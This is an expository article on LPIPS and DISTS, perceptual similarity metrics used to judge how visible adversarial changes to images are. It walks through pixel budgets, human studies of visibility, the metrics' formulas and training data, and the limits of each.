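# LPIPS and DISTS as measures of how visible adversarial changes to an image are

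## What has to be measured in an adversarial image

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) and DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity) compare an altered image with its original and return one number for how different the two look, with 0 meaning no measured difference. Both use the internal responses of a neural network, and their designers fitted both to human judgements. They are called full-reference metrics because they need the original as well as the altered copy. Researchers who build or test adversarial images report these scores as evidence that an attack is hard to see.

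An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person still sees the same thing. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) write this as three conditions in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*: the model classifies the original image x correctly, it classifies the altered image x̂ as something else, and D(x, x̂) ≤ ε, where D is a distance between images and ε is a threshold. Anyone with the model can check the first two conditions by running it on both images. The third is harder because D has to approximate how different the images look to a person.

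### A budget of 8/255 on a small image

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, or 150,528 numbers. Each number runs from 0 to 255, and most software divides by 255 so that the range becomes 0 to 1. The perturbation δ is the altered image minus the original, so it too consists of 150,528 numbers. Attack papers usually give its size as an Lp norm, most often one of these two:

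- L-infinity, the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|
- L2, the ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)

An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8 steps out of 255, so a value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, nudges all the values in the direction that raises the model's error, cuts any change larger than 8 steps back to 8, and repeats. The budget doesn't limit how many values change. L2 is 0.03 if a single value moves by 8 steps and 12.2 if all of them do, but L-infinity is 8/255 in both cases.

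If the left half of a picture is black and the right half is white, moving the boundary one pixel to the right turns one column of 224 pixels from white to black. This changes 672 values by the full 1.0. L-infinity is then 1, the largest value it can take, and L2 is √672, or about 25.9. That is more than twice the largest L2 the attack could reach within its budget, yet hardly anyone would notice the change. A real photograph has many edges, and shifting it adds to L2 at each of them.

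People mostly miss such shifts. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) showed 30 people pairs of 256 by 256 pixel crops side by side, warned them that one might be shifted, and asked whether the two were the same. They answered "same" for 93.3% of identical pairs, 80.7% of pairs one pixel apart and 56.0% of pairs two pixels apart. Sharif and colleagues give two examples at 32 by 32 pixels, a dog and a horse, that were slightly moved or rotated and still look like their originals. Their L2 distances from the originals are at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43.

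### Three claims about visibility

"Imperceptible" can mean several things in this literature. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attacks by what the attacker has to achieve, and three of their categories correspond to claims that papers often merge:

- **Indistinguishable:** a person who has the original for comparison cannot tell the altered image from it.
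- **Non-suspicious:** a person who sees only the altered image takes it for a real, unmodified one.
- **Content-preserving:** a person would still give the altered image the same label.

The attack determines which claim matters. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. The viewers also want the stream to get past the filter and will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border, so the stream only has to preserve its content. An attacker who needs a picture to pass a human moderator has a harder task, but the moderator has no original to compare it with.

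A full-reference metric addresses the claim that the altered image is indistinguishable from the original, since it compares the two as a viewer shown both would. If nobody can tell them apart, the other two claims also hold, because the altered image looks as natural as the original and will get the same label. But a large distance refutes neither of those two claims. Changing a beige wall to light green puts the picture far from its original by almost any measure, yet a viewer who hasn't seen the original would see an ordinary wall and name the same objects in the room.

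To test whether images are non-suspicious, researchers have to show them alone. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) showed each participant 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, drawn at random so that participants would not necessarily see both versions of a scene. Participants rated each image from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack passes if the study shows that the mean ratings of real and altered images are within 0.2 of each other. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small or careless study would also fail to find one. With 346 participants, none of six unrestricted attacks passed. Three recolour the image and three regenerate it with a diffusion model, all without a pixel budget.

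Careful work can still confuse how much an image differs from its original with how it looks on its own. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists L1 and L2 norms (L1 adds up the absolute changes) under "Imperceptibility" in its main results table. Both norms compare an image with its original, but people in the paper's user studies judged images without the originals beside them.

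### The case against the pixel budget

Sharif and colleagues argued in 2018 that a small Lp norm is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for two images to look alike. Shifts and rotations show that it is not necessary. To show that it is not sufficient, they asked 399 people to label small images. Some people saw originals, some saw ordinary adversarial examples, and others saw images at about the same distance from the originals but designed to mislead people too. For L0, which counts changed pixels, one of the researchers made these last images by redrawing handwritten digits in a photo editor. For L2 and L-infinity, an algorithm searched for images with low structural similarity to the original.

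| Distance from the original | Correct labels, originals | Correct labels, ordinary attack | Correct labels, designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (small photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 (small photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

So at the same L2 distance, an image may keep its label for nearly everyone or lose it for almost half. L2 distance therefore doesn't guarantee even content preservation, the weakest of the three claims, and any image that people label differently is also plainly distinguishable from the original. The result is limited by the small images, which were 28 or 32 pixels a side, and by the large L-infinity distance of 0.1, which is about 25/255, or three times the budget in the worked example. Sharif and colleagues also warn against concluding that earlier attacks were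 visible, because a norm may permit bad images that a particular attack never produces.

Newer studies test budgets closer to current practice. M-Attack-V2, the method of Zhao and colleagues, alters a photograph so that commercial vision-language models describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. In one of their studies, ten people each looked at 40 images and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. Each set had ten images from each of four attacks, all with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The participants picked 84% of the AnyAttack images, 54% from SSA-CWA, 32% from M-Attack-V2 and 30% from its predecessor, M-Attack.

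The study supports a ranking of the attacks, but these shares are not detection rates. The researchers told participants that half the images were perturbed when all of them were, and everyone had to pick 20 out of 40, so the four shares average 50% whatever people saw. Still, a gap of more than fifty points between attacks with the same budget is hard to attribute to chance, even with ten people. L2 size explains part of the difference. AnyAttack and SSA-CWA have L2 sizes of 0.057 and 0.060 on the paper's scale, against 0.036 for M-Attack and 0.044 for M-Attack-V2. But people picked SSA-CWA images far less often than AnyAttack images, even though SSA-CWA has the larger L2.

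A study in the same paper does report detection rates, but only for M-Attack-V2. Participants saw 25 perturbed and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each as perturbed or clean. At a budget of 16/255, they caught 42% of the perturbed images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, the rates were 27.4% and about 7%.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people much the same question and got a very different answer at 8/255. Participants saw photographs of birds at 224 by 224 pixels, one at a time, and said whether each was perturbed. They almost always missed the change at 1/255. A majority noticed it from 4/255, and the detection rate passed 80% at 8/255, the usual budget in robustness research.

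The two studies' figures for 8/255, 27.4% and over 80%, are so far apart that neither can serve as the general visibility of that budget. The attacks account for only part of the gap. Redgrave and Czajka first showed every participant an example at 8/255, so people knew what to look for. Each participant also saw every bird in all five versions, from clean to 8/255, and could compare them from memory. The perturbations also targeted different models, two bird classifiers in one study and a group of image encoders in the other. Separating these causes would take a study that tests several attacks under one protocol.

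Part of the reason is where the changes fall. Grain that disappears in foliage stands out against a clear sky, and *VIP* (2025), a study of attacks that hide image content from vision-language models, reports that changes within a fixed budget are most visible in uniform regions. Visibility also depends on how much of the image an attack changes. In *VeilLens* (2026), which compares ways of protecting street scenes from automated analysis, two attacks with the same bound of 8/255 differ by a factor of 7.7 in LPIPS. One changes 99.3% of the pixels and the other 61.3%. LPIPS varies between images even with a single attack set-up. In *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, it averages 0.09 at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

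### From pixels to structure and features

The oldest widely used alternative to pixel norms is SSIM, the structural similarity index, which Zhou Wang and colleagues published in 2004. It slides a small window over both images and compares three things inside it: average brightness, contrast, and how closely the two patterns rise and fall together. In its usual form the score for one window is

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + a)(2σ₁₂ + b) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + a)(σ₁² + σ₂² + b)]

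μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightness in the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of brightness, σ₁₂ is the covariance between the windows, and a and b are small constants that prevent division by zero. The image's score is the average over all windows, and a score of 1 means the two images are identical.

SSIM still compares the same position in both images, so it has some of the same problem. Sharif and colleagues computed an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse and its slightly transformed copy. The SSIM was higher when they replaced one actor's face with another's (0.95) than when they added some uniform noise to the original photograph (0.87), which means the face swap counted as the smaller change.

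LPIPS and DISTS compare images inside a convolutional network, a neural network built from layers of small filters. A filter is a grid of weights, often 3 by 3, that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, called a feature map or channel, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. The network learns the filters while it trains to classify photographs.

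Each later layer applies its filters to the previous layer's feature maps, so later maps respond to larger and more complex patterns, such as fur or a wheel. Both metrics can use a network called VGG. Its first layer turns a 224 by 224 image into 64 maps of the same size, and its last convolutional layers produce 512 maps of 14 by 14. LPIPS takes a weighted distance between the maps of the two images, while DISTS compares the maps' averages and correlations. Ideally, changes that people notice alter these maps more than changes they overlook.

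### Checking a metric against people

Testing whether people can see an adversarial change requires experiments with viewers, and the type of experiment determines what it can show. In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test, a person sees an original and two altered versions and says which version is closer to the original. The resulting ranking doesn't show whether either change is visible, because the person must choose one version even if both are obviously damaged or both look perfect. A just-noticeable-difference (JND) test measures visibility more directly by briefly showing a person two images and asking whether they are the same or different.

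A same-or-different test needs identical pairs as a control, because people report differences that are not there. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) ran such a test with no time limit, and participants called 13% of identical pairs different. An attack is therefore effectively invisible in that test if participants call the attacked image different from the original 13% of the time.

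Researchers usually summarize how well a metric agrees with human ratings with a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores fit a straight line, while Spearman's rank correlation depends only on their order. Suppose a metric gives four images distances of 1, 2, 3 and 100, and people rate their damage 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both put the images in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.79.

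L2 matches human ratings better than the arguments against it suggest, by both Pearson and rank correlation. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) had 18 people compare 360 adversarial images with their originals and rate the damage on a five-point scale. The researchers fitted a curve to each metric's scores before computing its Pearson correlation with the ratings. L-infinity did badly, at 0.517 (Pearson) and 0.645 (rank). L2 reached 0.914 and 0.958, and SSIM 0.936 and 0.939, so L2's ordering of the images was slightly closer to the human one than SSIM's.

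Two features of the study favour L2. First, the attacks ranged from undetectable to grossly visible (one changed pixel values by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1), and almost any measure of size can rank changes that vary so widely. Second, all six attacks add a noise-like pattern to pixel values. None moves pixels or recolours an object, which are the changes where L2 matches human perception least.

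## How LPIPS computes a distance between two images

LPIPS runs both images through the same pretrained network and measures how far apart the network's responses are. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS along with BAPPS, the dataset of human judgements used to fit it. Researchers were already training image generators with a "perceptual loss", the distance between a VGG network's responses to two images, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how well such distances match what people see.

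### From feature maps to one number

The backbone is a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. Zhang and colleagues built versions of the metric on VGG (58.9 MB), AlexNet (9.1 MB) and SqueezeNet (2.8 MB). With VGG and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the computation runs as follows:

1. Pass both images through the backbone and keep the feature maps from five layers. These layers have 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 maps, on grids that shrink from 224 by 224 positions to 14 by 14.
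2. At each position in a layer, collect the value from every map. This list of numbers is the channel vector. Divide it by its own length, so that its new length is 1.
3. Subtract the altered image's vector from the original's vector at the same position.
4. Weight and square the difference in each channel, and add up the results.
5. Average these sums over all positions in the layer.
6. Add the averages of the five layers.

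Zhang and colleagues' formula, in slightly simpler notation, is

d(x, x̂) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − bₗₚ)‖²

Here l runs over the layers and p over the Nₗ positions in layer l. aₗₚ and bₗₚ are the normalised channel vectors of the original and the altered image. wₗ holds the layer's weights, one per channel, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

Suppose a layer has two channels and a two-by-two grid of positions, and all weights are 1. At one position, the original image produces (3, 4) and the altered image produces (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so normalising them gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The difference is (−0.2, 0.2), and its squared length is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the responses at the other three positions are the same for both images, the layer contributes 0.08 / 4 = 0.02 to the score. If the altered image had produced (6, 8) instead of (4, 3), its normalised vector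 would also be (0.6, 0.8), and the layer would contribute 0.

If all weights are 1, the squared distance at a position equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. VGG's responses at these layers are never negative, so the angle can't exceed 90 degrees and a position can't contribute more than 2. The learned weights change that limit, but the formula doesn't cap the total at 1, so a score of 0.1 doesn't mean the images are 10% different.

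The printed formula multiplies the difference by the weight and then squares the product, but the software squares the difference first and then multiplies by the weight. The software's order appears in torch-fidelity's *Source code for torch_fidelity.sample_similarity_lpips*, which adapts Zhang and colleagues' own program and loads their VGG weights. With weights of 0.5 and 0.1, the position in the example contributes 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.024 in the software. The printed formula gives 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0104, less than half as much.

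The paper's formula squares the weights along with the differences, while the software multiplies the squared differences by the weights. The paper's training procedure fits the software better. Zhang and colleagues forced the weights to be non-negative so that a larger difference in a channel could never reduce the distance between two patches, but squaring the weights would make this constraint unnecessary. Both versions describe the same family of metrics, because a weight in the software is the square of a weight in the formula. But anyone who programs LPIPS from the paper and then loads the published weights will get wrong scores.

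LPIPS is also the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors, one for each image. *Proxies for Distortion and Consistency with Applications for Real-World Image Restoration* (2025) builds each vector by joining all of the image's weighted, normalised responses and dividing each layer's entries by √Nₗ.

For a 224 by 224 pixel image, VGG produces a feature vector with about 6.1 million entries, while the image itself has 150,528 numbers. LPIPS is a squared distance between these vectors, so doubling every feature difference quadruples the score, and an LPIPS of 0.2 represents a distance about 1.4 times as large as an LPIPS of 0.1.

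### What each step discards

Two images can look different and still get a low score if one of the steps removes the difference. This happens first in the backbone, because training a classifier makes it respond similarly to images of the same class, including some that look different to a person. Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)*, object that nobody knows exactly which differences such features leave out, and suspect that metrics built on classifiers favour similar content over subtle changes in texture or position. VGG also loses precise location. The first of the five layers has one position per pixel, but each position in the last corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels.

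Normalisation removes the overall strength of the response and keeps only the proportions between channels, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) count as equal. It also magnifies weak responses. The vectors (0.03, 0.04) and (0.04, 0.03) are a hundred times smaller than those in the example, but their squared distance after normalisation is still 0.08. A faint change in a flat area can therefore count as much as a strong change along an edge.

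Whether normalising helps depends on the kind of change. *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2022) compared several deep metrics with and without this step. Normalising improved their results on rotated images, but all of them did poorly on images with colour stains. On BAPPS the gain was small, probably because shifts and rotations are more common there than stain-like changes.

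In the calibrated AlexNet version, about half of the 1,152 learned weights are zero, which removes their channels from the distance. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of zero weights fell from 79.7% in the first layer to 27.7% in the fifth. The early layers can still matter, because their remaining channels can have large weights. LPIPS squares the feature differences, which removes their direction, so the score is the same whichever image is the original.

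Averaging over positions loses where a change occurs and how concentrated it is. A squared distance of 0.08 at one of four positions and zero at the other three contributes as much as 0.02 at all four, though a viewer may see the first as a blemish and the second as light grain. Adding the layers together then hides whether the images differ in fine detail or in larger patterns. These details are visible only in the separate layers or in a map of the distances before averaging.

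### The human judgements in BAPPS

BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity) contains about 484,000 two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) judgements on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. The judgements took about three seconds each on average. Zhang and colleagues recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and mixed in trials with an obvious answer to check their attention. About 90% of the participants got at least 14 of 15 such trials right.

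The researchers chose small patches so that they could cover many more distortions than full photographs would have allowed, and to keep people's attention on local appearance, since a patch that size rarely shows a whole scene. LPIPS learned from patches about a twelfth the area of a 224 by 224 image, and nobody in the experiment judged whether a change stood out in a complete picture.

| Group | Distortions | Use |
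|---|---|---|
| Photometric | Shifts in lightness and colour, changes in contrast and saturation | Training and testing |
| Noise | Uniform white noise; Gaussian white, pink, blue and coloured noise; checkerboard artefacts | Training and testing |
| Blur | Gaussian blur, bilateral filtering | Training and testing |
| Spatial | Shifts, several kinds of warping, ghosting, chromatic aberration | Training and testing |
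| Compression | JPEG | Training and testing |
| Network-generated | Outputs of 96 small networks that reconstruct damaged patches | Training and testing |
| Real algorithms | Outputs of superresolution, frame interpolation, video deblurring and colourisation | Testing only |

Zhang and colleagues use the term "traditional distortions" for the groups from photometric changes to compression. They used 20 of these singly and 308 combinations in which one distortion follows another. The training set has 151,400 triplets (an original and two distorted versions of it) with two judgements each. The test sets have 36,300 triplets with five judgements each, and their originals come from different photographs than those in the training set.

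Although BAPPS contains plenty of noise, Zhang and colleagues did not optimise any of its distortions to make a classifier err, as an attack such as PGD does. Some of the 96 networks were trained against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated patches from real ones, but this training pushes their output towards looking real. Good results on BAPPS therefore do not show how well LPIPS works on adversarial images.

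### Fitting the weights

Zhang and colleagues needed a way to learn distances from people's choices between two patches. For each triplet, LPIPS computes d₀, the distance from the original to one distorted patch, and d₁, the distance to the other. A small additional network, G, takes the two distances and predicts the probability that a person picks the second patch. G has two layers of 32 units and a single output.

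Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

L = −h log G(d₀, d₁) − (1 − h) log(1 − G(d₀, d₁))

where h is 1 if both judges chose the second patch, 0 if both chose the first, and 0.5 if they disagreed. If both chose the second patch and G predicts 0.8, the loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. If G predicts 0.2, it is 1.61. Each training step adjusts the weights and G together to reduce the loss, and then sets any negative weight to zero. The researchers also tried a loss that demands a fixed margin between the two distances, but the small network worked better.

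G is used only during training, and LPIPS returns d. The training data record which of two patches is closer, and G can adapt to any scale of distances. Doubling every weight would double every score, but a suitably adjusted G would make the same predictions. Training therefore doesn't tie any particular LPIPS value to the point at which people start to notice a change.

Zhang and colleagues trained three variants of the metric:

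- **lin** keeps the pretrained backbone fixed and learns only the channel weights, 1,472 of them for VGG.
- **tune** starts from the pretrained backbone and adjusts all of its filters as well.
- **scratch** starts from random filters and learns everything from the human judgements.

The LPIPS software, described in *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, includes ready-made lin versions for all three backbones, so an LPIPS score in a paper on adversarial images will normally come from lin.

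### Agreement with people's choices

Zhang and colleagues score a metric on BAPPS by the share of people who chose the patch to which the metric assigns the smaller distance. If four out of five people chose one patch, a metric scores 80% for assigning that patch the smaller distance and 20% for assigning it the larger one. Guessing scores 50% on average. They score people by the same rule. If a fraction p chose one patch, the expected score of a person picked at random is p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% for a split of four to one.

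| Method | Traditional and network-generated distortions | Real algorithms | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |
| L2 | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 69.7% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Untrained network | 70.6% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| SqueezeNet, uncalibrated | 78.0% | 64.0% | 68.6% |
| SqueezeNet, lin | 79.8% | 65.1% | 70.0% |
| SqueezeNet, tune | 79.9% | 64.5% | 69.6% |
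| AlexNet, uncalibrated | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| AlexNet, lin | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| AlexNet, tune | 80.6% | 64.3% | 69.7% |
| VGG, uncalibrated | 75.7% | 62.6% | 67.0% |
| VGG, lin | 79.4% | 64.1% | 69.2% |
| VGG, tune | 81.4% | 64.0% | 69.8% |

Most of the improvement over L2 and SSIM comes from the pretrained features. With all weights set to 1, the three backbones score 67.0% to 68.9%, against about 63% for the older metrics. A network with random filters scores only 64.3%, so the layered structure alone doesn't explain the improvement. The features can be learned without labels, since a network trained to solve jigsaw puzzles made from unlabelled photographs scores 68.1%.

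The real algorithms are the best test of calibration because their outputs appear only in the test sets. The closest training examples are the network-generated distortions, which Zhang and colleagues designed to imitate such outputs. On the real algorithms, the lin variant gained 1.1 points for SqueezeNet, 0.3 for AlexNet and 1.5 for VGG. The gains are small, but 11 of the 12 combinations of backbone and task improved.

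Adjusting the whole backbone raised scores on the kinds of distortion used in training, but the adjusted networks did worse than lin on the real algorithms. On their poster, Zhang and colleagues attribute this weaker transfer to overfitting. AlexNet scored one point lower than with lin, which put it below its uncalibrated version, while VGG scored only 0.1 lower. The scratch variants did about as well as lin on the real algorithms, scoring 64.3% for SqueezeNet, 65.2% for AlexNet and 64.6% for VGG.

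The scores look low partly because people often disagree. Zhao, Lin and Zhu (2026), in *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment*, calculated that a perfect metric, one that always matches the majority, would score 79.7% on BAPPS. They average over triplets rather than over the six test sets, which puts the human score at 73.1% instead of 73.9%. The usable range is therefore from 50% to about 80%, so the 6.6-point gap between L2 and the calibrated AlexNet version is larger than it seems.

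The human score of 73.9% also overstates how often two different people agree. With five votes per triplet, the expression p² + (1 − p)² compares each vote with all five, including itself, so a fifth of the comparisons always match. Removing these self-comparisons leaves (0.739 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 67%. On these patches, then, LPIPS agrees with a viewer's choice at least as often as another viewer does. The ceiling of 79.7% is too high for a similar reason, since the larger side of five votes would average 69% even if viewers chose at random.

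LPIPS's advantage over older metrics depends partly on which distortions BAPPS includes. On the traditional distortions in BAPPS, FSIMc, a handcrafted metric, scores 61.4%, while the uncalibrated backbones score 70.1% to 73.3%. But on TID2013, an older dataset of 25 photographs with 24 kinds of distortion, Zhang and colleagues found that uncalibrated AlexNet only came close to FSIMc. They attribute the difference to the shifts and warps in BAPPS, which metrics such as SSIM were not designed to handle. LPIPS therefore has less room to improve on simpler measures when an attack adds noise without shifting or warping the image. This is consistent with the good results for L2 in the rating study by Fezza and colleagues.

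### From preference to visibility

Because forced choices don't reveal whether a distortion is visible, Zhang and colleagues added a just-noticeable-difference (JND) test. Participants saw the original and the distorted patch for one second each, with a quarter-second gap between them. The test collected three answers for each of 9,600 pairs. Every participant judged 160 of these pairs and 40 control pairs, 32 of identical patches and 8 with heavy noise.

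Participants answered "same" for 70.4% of the controls. Even if they recognised all the heavy noise, they called about 12% of identical pairs different, close to the 13% that Aydin and colleagues measured. They answered "same" for only 27.9% of the distorted pairs, so they noticed most BAPPS distortions even in a one-second glance. The dataset therefore has relatively few examples near the limit of visibility, where an attacker who wants to stay unseen would operate.

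The researchers scored each metric on this test by sorting the pairs from smallest distance to largest and measuring how consistently the pairs that people called the same ranked first. Across methods, scores on the forced-choice test and the JND test were strongly correlated (.928). This is good evidence that the forced choices capture more than each participant's own idea of similarity.

The .928 is a correlation between methods' average results on two tests, where each data point is a whole method, such as a network trained in a particular way. It doesn't measure how accurately LPIPS predicts visibility. It would be just as high if every method predicted visibility poorly, as long as the methods that did better on one test also did better on the other. On the JND test, every method plotted scored below 65 out of 100, where a random ordering would score roughly 28.

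### Why the backbones are still AlexNet and VGG

AlexNet dates from 2012 and VGG from 2014, but replacing them with a newer, much more accurate classifier may not improve LPIPS. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2018 that features which are better for classification and detection are also better models of perceived similarity. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, tested this with 722 networks and found that it holds only up to a modest level of accuracy. They trained the networks on 64 by 64 pixel images, to match BAPPS, and left the features uncalibrated.

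Beyond that level, better classifiers agreed less with people. ResNet-18 classified 52.0% of the small ImageNet images correctly and scored 68.5 on BAPPS, while EfficientNet-B5 classified 66.3% correctly and scored 67.2. The best scores came from networks with 20% to 40% accuracy. Some shallow networks, stopped after a few passes through the training data, reached 70.2 without being fitted to human judgements. This matched the best variant that Zhang and colleagues had trained on BAPPS.

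Kumar and colleagues could not find the cause. They found no correlation between a network's sensitivity to distortions and its score, which counts against the natural explanation that better classifiers respond less to distortions. They did find that measures based on global summaries of the feature maps matched human judgments better than measures that compare the maps position by position, as LPIPS does.

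## How DISTS combines texture and structure

LPIPS compares feature maps position by position, so its score rises when details move, even if the picture looks the same. Two pieces cut from one photograph of a lawn show the same grass, but the blades lie in different places and nearly every pixel differs. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) compared a picture of grass with a second sample of the same grass and with a JPEG-compressed copy. People rated the second sample above the compressed copy, but LPIPS, SSIM and six other metrics ranked the compressed copy higher because most of its detail was still in the same place as in the original.

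Ding and colleagues built DISTS to rate two samples of the same texture as similar, as people do, while still detecting real damage to an image. They use "texture" to mean an area of repeated elements whose positions, sizes and colours vary at random, such as grass, pebbles or bark. Viewers hardly care which sample of a texture they see, but they do care how the parts of a face or a printed word fit together. DISTS measures this arrangement, or structure, with a separate term.

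### Two changes to VGG

DISTS uses the same VGG network as one version of LPIPS and takes features from the same five layers. Ding and colleagues changed the network in two ways but kept its original filters.

The first change affects the steps where VGG halves the size of its maps by max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each two-by-two block. For example, max pooling in pairs turns the row (0, 1, 0, 0), which has one strong response, into (1, 0). Moving the response one position to the right changes the output to (0, 1), but moving it one position to the left leaves the output unchanged. Engineers call this error aliasing, and it makes the features of a slightly shifted image unpredictable.

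DISTS uses L2 pooling instead, which squares the responses, averages neighbouring ones and takes the square root:

P(a) = √(g ∗ a²)

Here a is a feature map and g is a small blurring window that moves two positions at a time. Suppose the window has weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ and is centred first on position 1 and then on position 3. As a single response of 1 moves from position 1 to 2 to 3, the output changes gradually from (0.71, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.71).

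The idea comes from *Geodesics of learned representations* (2015), in which Hénaff and Simoncelli looked for the most direct path in VGG's feature space between an image and a slightly transformed copy. If the features handle movement well, the images along this path should show the movement. With max pooling, the middle image looked like a double exposure, while L2 pooling gave a path close to the true movement.

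The second change adds the raw image as a "zeroth layer" with three maps, one per colour, which brings the total number of maps to 1,475. Because VGG discards information, a metric that used only its features could score two different images as identical. Including the raw pixels ensures that different images always have different representations.

Ding and colleagues demonstrated the benefit with an image-recovery test. They started from a damaged picture and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to lower its distance from the original. If only the original has a distance of 0, and the search doesn't get stuck, the damaged picture should turn into the original. Using DISTS as the distance recovered the original from both a heavily compressed copy and a very noisy one. Using LPIPS restored most of the noisy picture but left visible artefacts.

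Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) ran the same test on 17 metrics in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*. Every search greatly improved the score, but many produced an image that looked worse than the starting point. DISTS was among the few metrics that recovered the original. However, it can be slow, and it needs many more steps than SSIM when starting from random noise.

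### Channel averages as a description of texture

To compare textures such as grass, DISTS needs a description that stays the same when the blades move. Ding and colleagues use the average of each feature map over the whole image. If a map responds to thin vertical lines, its average roughly measures how much of the image contains them, wherever they are.

The researchers tested this description by synthesizing textures, an approach that goes back to the vision researcher Béla Julesz. If a set of measurements captures everything that matters about a texture, any two images with the same measurements should look alike. They started from a random image and adjusted it until its 1,475 averages matched those of a photographed texture. The result looked like the same material in a new arrangement. Averages from the early layers determined only brightness and colour, and those from later layers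 added shapes.

The results looked better than those of an older model with 710 measurements and worse than those of a model with about 306,000. Ding and colleagues also take the success from different starting images as a sign that the description resists adversarial examples, but they did not attack the metric in this test.

An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so many images share any given set of 1,475 averages. This is useful for grass, because two patches can look alike without having the same pixels. In a portrait, however, the averages could match even if the face looked wrong, so DISTS also needs the structure term.

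### The two terms and their weighted sum

For each feature map, let μ₁ and μ₂ be the averages in the original and the altered image, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances, and σ₁₂ the covariance between the two maps. The texture and structure terms are

t = (2μ₁μ₂ + c) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + c)

s = (2σ₁₂ + c) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + c)

and the score is

DISTS = 1 − Σₖ (αₖtₖ + βₖsₖ)

where k runs over the 1,475 maps. The weights αₖ and βₖ are positive and add up to 1, and c is a small constant, 0.000001. For identical images every t and s is 1, so DISTS is 0.

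The texture and structure terms are the two factors of SSIM. SSIM multiplies them within small windows of the image, while DISTS computes them over whole feature maps and adds them, so DISTS doesn't produce a map of where the damage is.

The texture term t depends on the ratio of the two averages. It is 0.8 whether the average doubles from 1 to 2 or from 0.01 to 0.02. Like the normalisation in LPIPS, this lets maps with weak responses count as much as maps with strong ones.

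The structure term, s, depends on whether the two maps are high and low in the same places. It is 1 if they match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is high exactly where the other is low. Suppose an attack adds random noise of plus or minus 8/255 to every pixel value. If the pixel values in the photograph have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, s for the raw image falls only to 0.99. In a flat, hazy photograph with a standard deviation of 0.05, it falls to 0.84. The same noise lowers s more in a low-contrast photograph, where people also notice it more.

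DISTS measures contrast over the whole image. In a photograph of a forest under a clear sky, the contrast of the trees also reduces the penalty for noise in the sky. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces a variant, A-DISTS, that separates texture from structure within small windows.

### Stripes that move and stripes that blur

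In a simple example, an image has only two feature maps, each with a texture weight of 0.4 and a structure weight of 0.1. The first responds to stripes and has the values (1, 0, 1, 0) at four positions. The second responds to edges and is 1 everywhere.

In one altered image, the stripes move by one position to (0, 1, 0, 1), and the edge map doesn't change. In another, blur changes every value in the stripe map to 0.5 and reduces the edge map from 1 to 0.

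| | Stripes: texture | Stripes: structure | Edges: texture | Edges: structure | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Blurred | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

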